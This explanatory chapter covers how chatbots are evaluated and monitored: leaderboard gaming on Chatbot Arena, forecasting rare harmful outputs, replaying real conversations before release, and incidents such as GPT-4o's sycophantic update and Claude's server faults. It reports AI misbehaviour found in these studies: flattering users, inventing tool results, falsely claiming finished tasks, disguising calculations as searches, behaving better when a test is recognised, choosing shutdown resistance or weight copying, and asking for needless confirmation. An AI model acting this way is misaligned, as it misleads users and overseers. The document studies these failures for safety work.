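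To test how much such data can help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each copy trained for 1,300 steps, with 128 examples per step. The only difference was the share of examples from the Arena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks.

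The test was Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 English prompts selected from the Arena. For each prompt, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives scores on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
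| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. If Arena voters had given the same verdicts, the first model would be 205 points behind Llama and the third would be level with it. The knowledge score fell slightly, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because a multiple-choice test does not show whether a model has become better at open-ended conversation. Data from the Arena might be better training for conversation than Cohere's other data, in which case the model would have improved for users elsewhere too. A test with open-ended prompts from another source could distinguish between the two explanations.

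Memorising prompts is unlikely to produce such a large gain on the live site by itself. Suppose that 9% of a month's prompts are repeats and that a model trained on the earlier ones wins every comparison on them. Against an equally good opponent, it wins half of the rest, so its overall win rate is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.5 = 54.5%, which is a lead of 31 rating points. The actual benefit would be smaller, since training on prompts such as "hello" gives few models much of an advantage. A developer probably benefits more from learning what kinds of prompts visitors write and which answers they prefer, which helps even when every prompt is new.

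### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that Arena-Hard is not the Arena. Arena-Hard has a fixed set of prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the 112% gain does not directly measure how people would vote on live prompts. Singh and colleagues chose it because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a test can rank existing models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of one that has trained on similar prompts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps on a closely related test, but not how many points it would add on the Arena itself.

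The larger dispute was about unreleased models. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 versions on the Arena before it released Llama 4, and that companies could publish only the best version's score. The highest of several uncertain scores is, on average, above that model's true score, even if all the versions are equally good. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest score among 50 identical models should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above their true score. LMArena's estimate is 11 points, and a simpler formula in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 18.

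LMArena adds that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive after the release. That is true if the versions are identical, but a version that is better on the Arena's prompts stays ahead however many votes it receives. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the site helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will choose the model that suits the Arena over the one that is best for their users. Who is right depends on how closely the Arena's prompts resemble those of other users.

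Chatbot Arena's prompts differ in some clear ways from those that deployed systems receive. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so visitors cannot paste in a long report, and it attracts many programmers. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Meta also tailored its entry to the voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

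LMArena also denied that it had favoured large companies, saying that any developer could test as many model versions as the site had room for. It maintained that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised to revise it to explicitly allow several versions per developer. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now includes this permission and lets developers see up to 20% of the votes on their unreleased models. According to its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), LMArena has recorded every change of method in a public log since September 2025.

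The rules of Arena (2026), updated that April, address the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the model is not public within two weeks of the score's publication, or differs from the one tested, the Arena removes it until it is evaluated again. These rules make it clearer which model a rating describes, but they don't prevent a company from learning from the prompts its models receive. It is hard to see how a live site could prevent this, since a model has to process a prompt to answer it.

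The Arena now also has a financial interest in its relations with these companies. It sells evaluations to AI developers, and by December 2025 this business had annualized revenue of more than $30 million.

### Fixed or live prompts

Arena-Hard tries to combine the two approaches by using a fixed selection of live prompts, chosen because they were complex or required specialist knowledge and problem-solving. In 2025, Singh and colleagues still described it as widely used. A developer can run it on a new model in an afternoon, without waiting for thousands of votes, and run it again a year later on the same questions. If the model and the judge have not changed either, any difference in the score is due to chance.

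But the set no longer resembles the prompts on the site it came from. Its 500 prompts are all in English, and by January 2025 more than two fifths of the Arena's prompts were in other languages. The set is also public, so its prompts can leak into training data, and a newer model may score higher partly because it has trained on them. Replacing the prompts would solve both problems, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

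The live ranking covers current topics and languages, but a score of 1500 in 2026 does not mean the same as it did in 2024, because the opponents, prompts and voters have all changed. Voters may have become more demanding, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests. This wouldn't be visible in the ratings if it affected all models equally, because they depend only on which of two answers people prefer. A model could fall in the ranking because it got worse, because better models arrived or because visitors began asking for things it does badly.

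When the Arena changes its scoring rules, it can recalculate earlier scores from its records. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced a new definition of how reliably an AI agent uses a computer's command line. Many models changed places, and the Arena promised to recalculate the earlier scores. It can't do this when the prompts change, because a model that has left the site never answered the new prompts.

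## Forecasting rare failures from past conversations

The Arena's ratings show which of two models people prefer. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how often it will fail, and some failures are too rare to appear in a test.

### What a test without failures allows

Suppose that a model answers 10,000 independent test prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

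(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 prompts, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

In 2025 ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. At that volume, the upper bound from 10,000 test prompts without a failure is 750,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but 10,000 prompts are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 7.5 billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of ChatGPT's traffic. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore expect that behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent once a model is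 in use.

The bound also requires the test prompts to be a random sample of what users will send. If 1% of current prompts are of a kind missing from the test, the model could fail on all of them, which would raise the bound from 0.03% to about 1.03%, or nearly 26 million failures a day.

### Forecasting from near misses

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

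Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to forecast failures that a test has not yet shown. Most of them work at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* of a bad answer. The developer can sample many answers and count the bad ones, or calculate the model's probability of writing one particular harmful sentence.
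2. Convert each probability into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is then −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign before *b*, apparently a slip.)

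The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which log *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

On the original scale, the line means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. With logarithms to base 10, −log *p* has gone from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast applies the same factor again and again:

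| One query in | −log *p* | Failure probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A test with one answer per query would probably have shown no failures here, but the developer can already expect the worst of a million queries to fail about one time in 20.

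Small errors in the measured values grow as the line is extended. If the second measured value had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would drop from 2.1% to 0.6%. The real method fits ten points instead of two, but all ten come from the top of the same test set.

The developer can also use the forecast to estimate how many queries will exceed a given failure probability, or the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment will be bad. That chance can be high even if every query is fairly safe. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

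### What Jones and colleagues tested

For the first set of tests, a version of Claude trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a harmful answer.

The second set used 107 multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as gaining power, resisting a shutdown or copying the model's weights elsewhere. Here the 100,000 varying texts were system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot to set it up for a particular job. The users in this set were not trying to cause harm, so the tests covered ordinary use as well as attacks.

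Jones and colleagues made most of their forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. They report average errors on a logarithmic scale. The table shows these as factors, so an error of 10 times means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Error, line through the top ten | Error, normal distribution |
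|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful sentence | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 19 times | 333 times |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The 47 in the first row partly reflects how small the probabilities were. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in 20 million is 50 times too low, but at either probability the query would be little use to an attacker. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points. However, Jones and colleagues report that only 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this covers the same forecasts as the 47, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor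 of at least 2,500.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each query at least 100 times, and the researchers counted the answers that contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5. In some cases, no test query produced the harmful information more than half the time, but a later query did. The method predicted this in 75% of those cases.

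For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line underestimated in 34% of the harmful-sentence forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that the line tends to overestimate because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the score that one query in 1,001 exceeds. On average, measured on a logarithmic scale, a smaller share of queries exceeds it, so the fitted scores climb too fast. A developer may not mind this bias. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found in tests on small models that methods that overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more.

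Jones and colleagues seem optimistic when they write that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They tested extrapolation over at most three factors of ten, while going from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT's traffic takes more than six. Schwarzer and Niekum add that for many common distributions, including the normal distribution, the line is actually a curve. A bend too slight to matter over three factors of ten can cause large errors over six.

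Another obstacle is that sampling thousands of answers to each query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce this by altering the model's internal calculations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, much as a developer weights test prompts to match current traffic. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, estimating a failure probability of about one in 10,000 took only 500.

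### When a new kind of query arrives

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it is false. They hope past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, but note that attackers adapt to a model and users try new things as models improve.

In the worked example, suppose that a new feature brings in requests that make up one prompt in 10,000, and that the model fails on half of them. A test set from before the feature contains none of these requests, so the forecast for one query in 10,000 remains 0.56%. But the worst of 10,000 real prompts could well fail half the time. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the model would fail on 125,000 of these requests.

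Even when the source of queries stays the same, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one split, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. Both groups were random parts of the same collection, so the error did not come from a change of source.

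Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a grid with traps. But the training uses a large collection of prompts that contains the rare kinds, so it gives no assurance about a kind of request that nobody has sent yet.

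New wording can also affect whether a model fails. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, with no hostile intent, could change its probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. An analyst who matches queries by meaning would count the reworded query as old, even though the model may be far more likely to fail on it. A low rate of new queries, measured by meaning, is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

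### Replaying recent conversations

OpenAI takes a more direct approach, which it called production evaluations in December 2025 and now calls deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, it has the model answer messages that users recently sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, after a program has removed identifying details.
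2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Have a program search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model label the known kinds.
5. Use the share of answers with each label as the forecast, and compare it with the share in real traffic after the release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four releases of the GPT-5 series. These included forbidden content, such as hate or graphic violence, and deception, such as inventing the results of a web search.

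The main advantage is that the prompts are real. Artificial tests are easy to recognise, and a model that recognises one may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Replay can also find problems nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 tended to do arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A retrospective replay showed that the automated search would have found this behaviour before release. This is only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many other new problems the automated search would catch.

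### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The most careful test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they made the final forecasts after the release but without knowing the results. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), does not mention this.

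The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
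| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been useful, because they correctly predicted large changes. The last two would have misled the developer. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted an improvement when the behaviour became three times as common. Across the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

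Williams and colleagues compared the replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that caused failures in the past. For forbidden content whose real rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests did so in 7. In three of their six misses, the older tests found no failures in either model, so they gave no direction. The rule of three explains why finding no failures is such weak evidence about rare ones.

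A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well as the replay. It was better in 9 of the 20 categories and slightly better on average. Williams and colleagues stress that the replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by at least half. But a forecast of no change is bound to do poorly in categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before the release which ones these will be.

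#### How much of the error came from changed queries

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's showed the effect of changed queries. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

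Changing queries were therefore the smaller problem in this release. The older conversations ended on 31 January and the new ones began on 12 March, so the gap was only six weeks. A longer gap or a major new feature could have a larger effect. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one model's period of use than between successive models, although updates to OpenAI's own instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have used only the latest conversations. But a short window misses seasonal requests, such as the tax questions that peaked on Claude in April.

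They also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by using older prompts. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, so age may not explain the whole difference. WildChat is public, so it is still useful to outside researchers, who have no access to OpenAI's logs. Predictions based on it correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

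Because the same model labels the answers before and after the release, none of these comparisons can reveal its consistent labeling errors. If it misses half of all invented facts both times, the forecast can match the outcome perfectly even though both rates are half of what they should be.

### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs exactly that often has a 37% chance of not appearing in a simulation of 200,000 answers. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it would happen 12,500 times daily.

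Replayed conversations don't show how users would react to the new model, because the users were talking to the old one. If the new model gives shorter answers, real users may ask more follow-up questions, and if it is better at law, they may bring it harder legal problems. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but simulated users may not change their habits as real people do.

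Users rarely ask for images before an image generator is released, so replaying conversations from that period would have missed the spike in image requests on ChatGPT in April 2025. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle such a change.

A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files and websites it used have often changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer wants to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

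GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, which is close to guessing. But GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated responses, so a different judge might notice flaws that it missed. The test used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own employees, whose work may differ from that of its customers.

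The ChatGPT replay excludes temporary chats, business accounts and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. If people prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the forecasts will be least reliable for those subjects, where mistakes can do the most harm.

### Rare queries and recent queries

Tail forecasting looks further into a fixed source of queries, while replay keeps the source up to date. They therefore find different failures:

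| Failure | Tail forecast from an old test set | Replay of recent conversations |
|---|---|---|
| On familiar queries, once in 10,000 answers | Yes | Yes |
| On familiar queries, once in 100 million answers | Perhaps, if the line holds | No |
| On a kind of query that appeared last month | No | Yes, if it is common enough |
| On a kind of query that arrives with the new model | No | No |

A developer could combine replay with forecasting by estimating a failure probability for each replayed conversation and extrapolating from the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecast while the model is in use. Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the conversations likely to cause failures, then correcting for the uneven sample.

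Sampling 1,000 answers to each of 200,000 conversations would take 200 million answers. The method of Angell and colleagues might reduce this to 10 or 20 million. The developer could reduce the number further by stopping early on conversations that are clearly safe, since only the highest probabilities affect the line.

This would still leave the last row of the table empty. Developers can write test prompts for a feature they are about to launch, and they can pay people to attack the model in new ways. But they have to monitor live traffic to find requests that nobody thought of before the release.

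## Telling a changed model from changed questions

Monitoring can show that a chatbot's answers have got worse without showing why. The developer may have changed the model, or users may be asking harder questions, and going back to the old model helps only in the first case. In 2023, even a test that kept the questions fixed led to a dispute about what had changed.

### A test made only of primes

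By July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse over the previous months. OpenAI denied having degraded it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. The researchers sent the same prompts to two *snapshots* of GPT-4, versions that OpenAI had frozen in March and June. One task was to say whether a number was prime. The March version answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers, and the June version for 2.4%.

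Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100% on that test, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero. They also tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. In their view, GPT-4's default answer had changed, and neither version could tell prime numbers from composite ones.

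Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. On all 1,000 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, much less than in the first test. If the results for the primes stayed the same, the accuracy on composites follows from the totals:

| Numbers tested | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites (calculated) | 70.4% | 99.8% |
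| Both sets together | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 (estimated) | 73% | 89% |

The last row covers the range of the original test, where only about 11% of numbers are prime. On a random number from that range, the June version would have been right more often than the March version. So the choice of numbers determines both how large the change looks and which version looks better.

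The choice also affects Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that both versions were equally bad. They left out composites with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't identify a composite from its last digit alone. Only about one composite in 20 in that range has no factor that small. The March version labelled nearly all the composites they kept as prime, but it recognised about 70% of the composites that Chen and colleagues added, so it was doing more than guessing.

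Another task in the revised paper is better evidence of a real decline. GPT-4 had to count the *happy numbers* in a range, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of the squares of their digits. With a prompt to reason step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version mostly answered that there was one happy number, whatever the range. Without that prompt, the earlier version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%, so the June version had lost almost all the benefit of reasoning step by step.

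The programming test had a different flaw. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy problems to GPT-4 and asked for "the code only". The share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the June version scored 70%, against March's 52%. Chance could nearly explain a rise of that size with only 50 problems. Chen and colleagues replied that ignoring the instruction was still a problem, because a program that runs the code automatically would have stopped working.

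They also found the opposite effect on questions that required searching Wikipedia. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, partly because the March version had often ignored the format that the surrounding software expected. The June version fit that format better, even though it fit another program's format less well.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability* (what it can do with the right prompt) from its *behaviour* (what it does with a particular prompt). Developers regularly adjust behaviour with further training, which can suppress an ability without removing it. In an October 2023 talk, they repeated that they saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, only that it needed slightly different prompts. The distinction matters to a developer deciding how to repair a model, but a user who keeps sending the old prompt gets a worse answer whether the model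 has lost the ability or only changed its behaviour.

### Splitting a change in score

Chen and colleagues knew that the model had changed, because they had kept the questions the same. In real use both can change at once. The change in the overall score then has two parts, each summed over all categories of question:

change in score = Σ (new share − old share) × old accuracy + Σ new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy).

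The first part is how much the new mix of questions would have changed the old model's overall accuracy. The second is how much the model's accuracy changed on each kind of question, weighted by how often users now ask it.

Suppose that a programming assistant gets short and long tasks, and a new version does better on both:

| Task | Old share | New share | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
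| Short | 80% | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| Long | 20% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 82% | 76% |

Users see more failures because overall accuracy has fallen by six points. The new mix lowered accuracy by 12 points (−0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = −12), and the better model raised it by 6 (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = +6). Going back to the old version would lower accuracy further, to 70%. A fixed test with the old mix would also mislead, because it would show accuracy rising from 82% to 85.6%.

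The improvement itself could easily cause such a shift, as people bring longer jobs to a better model. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that people may also have complained about GPT-4 because they notice more of a chatbot's limits the more they use it.

The size of each part depends on which mix and which accuracies the developer uses as weights. If the developer instead weights the change in accuracy by the old mix and the change in mix by the new accuracies, the parts are +3.6 and −9.6 points. They still add up to −6, but anyone who reports one part should say which weights they used.

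The second part can also be negative when the model hasn't changed, if the right answers change or the questions within a category become harder. To rule this out, a developer who has kept the old version can run it on the new questions and grade both versions by today's answers. In the example, the old version scores 82% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, and the new version scores 76% on the new ones. The 12-point drop comes from the questions, and the 6-point rise comes from the model. This also works for categories that have no old accuracy to put into the formula. Outside developers can do it only while the old version is available, and in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months.

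### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed every test.

OpenAI had tested the model on mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality. It had also checked the model's answers for dangerous content and reviewed how it responded on subjects such as suicide. Staff had talked to the model at length, and a small group of users had tried it in an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. The test results were generally good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but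 OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the A/B test. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked useful but together made the model too agreeable. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it used the same kind of ratings, and a model trained to please users will do well on them.

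OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days and decided by Sunday, 27 April, that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers.

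Here the model had clearly changed, but so had its use. OpenAI wrote that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in an answer about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet formula, so the same update would probably have done less damage in 2024. The shift also helps explain the gap in the tests, because personal advice had not been a main concern when OpenAI decided what to test.

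### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025 some of Claude's users complained that its answers had gotten worse, although Anthropic had not retrained the models they were using. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run Claude.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

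From 25 August, a second fault sometimes made a very unlikely word fragment look probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers. The third fault was in the fast, approximate method Anthropic used to pick out the most probable next fragments. With some settings, it dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

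Anthropic's routine checks consisted of benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer could still pass. The faults also affected different models and server types at different times, so the complaints contradicted one another. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The third fault could appear on one request and vanish on the next, even with the same prompt.

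When a fault affects only a small share of requests, average accuracy may barely change. Suppose that Sonnet 4 answered 90% of requests correctly on the right servers but only 60% on the wrong ones. In early August, its overall accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 89.8%, a drop that no ordinary benchmark would detect. In the worst hour, it would have been 85.2%.

Even so, such a fault can affect many users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting after 45 requests. The misrouted requests were less evenly spread than this, because follow-ups tended to go to the same server as the first request. Some users therefore got one poor answer after another, while most noticed nothing.

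Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became frequent, and users' specific examples helped it separate the three faults. It closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company corrected the routing, switched to an exact method for choosing word fragments and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

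### Claude Code and Codex

Complaints about Claude returned in the spring of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported them on 14 April, and nine days later Anthropic published an explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the models and the servers were working normally. The cause was three changes to the software around them:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
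|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| A fault that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic's tests had given little warning. They showed slightly lower quality with less reasoning, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed. The deletion fault passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Because of two unrelated experiments, Anthropic's staff did not see it either. Several weeks of testing showed no decline from the instruction to be brief. Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints. One of those tests showed a 3% drop.

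Anthropic now plans to run broad tests for every change to the system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. An outsider testing the models through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because the API was unaffected. Tests therefore have to go through the same software as users' requests.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its agent Codex in October 2025 and found a mixture of causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports a few small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and an error that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

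But the way people used Codex had also changed. When a session grows too long for the model, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Accuracy falls with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions contained at least one. Users were also connecting more outside tools, though OpenAI recommends simple setups for the best results. The new mix of sessions would therefore have lowered average quality even without a fault.

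OpenAI had encouraged this shift by adding compaction, which summarizes a session so that people can keep working in it when they would once have had to restart. OpenAI improved how Codex makes these summaries and added a warning that long conversations can be less accurate. The account doesn't include an estimate of how much each cause contributed to the decline, and OpenAI's own usage figures had not shown an obvious decline.

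### What to run every day

A developer can hold the questions constant by sending the same prompts every day through the public version of the product. If the score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the system has changed. Answers normally vary somewhat even when the system stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran each of two versions of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions. Between runs of the same version, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed. The repeated runs make it possible to estimate how much of that 27% was chance.

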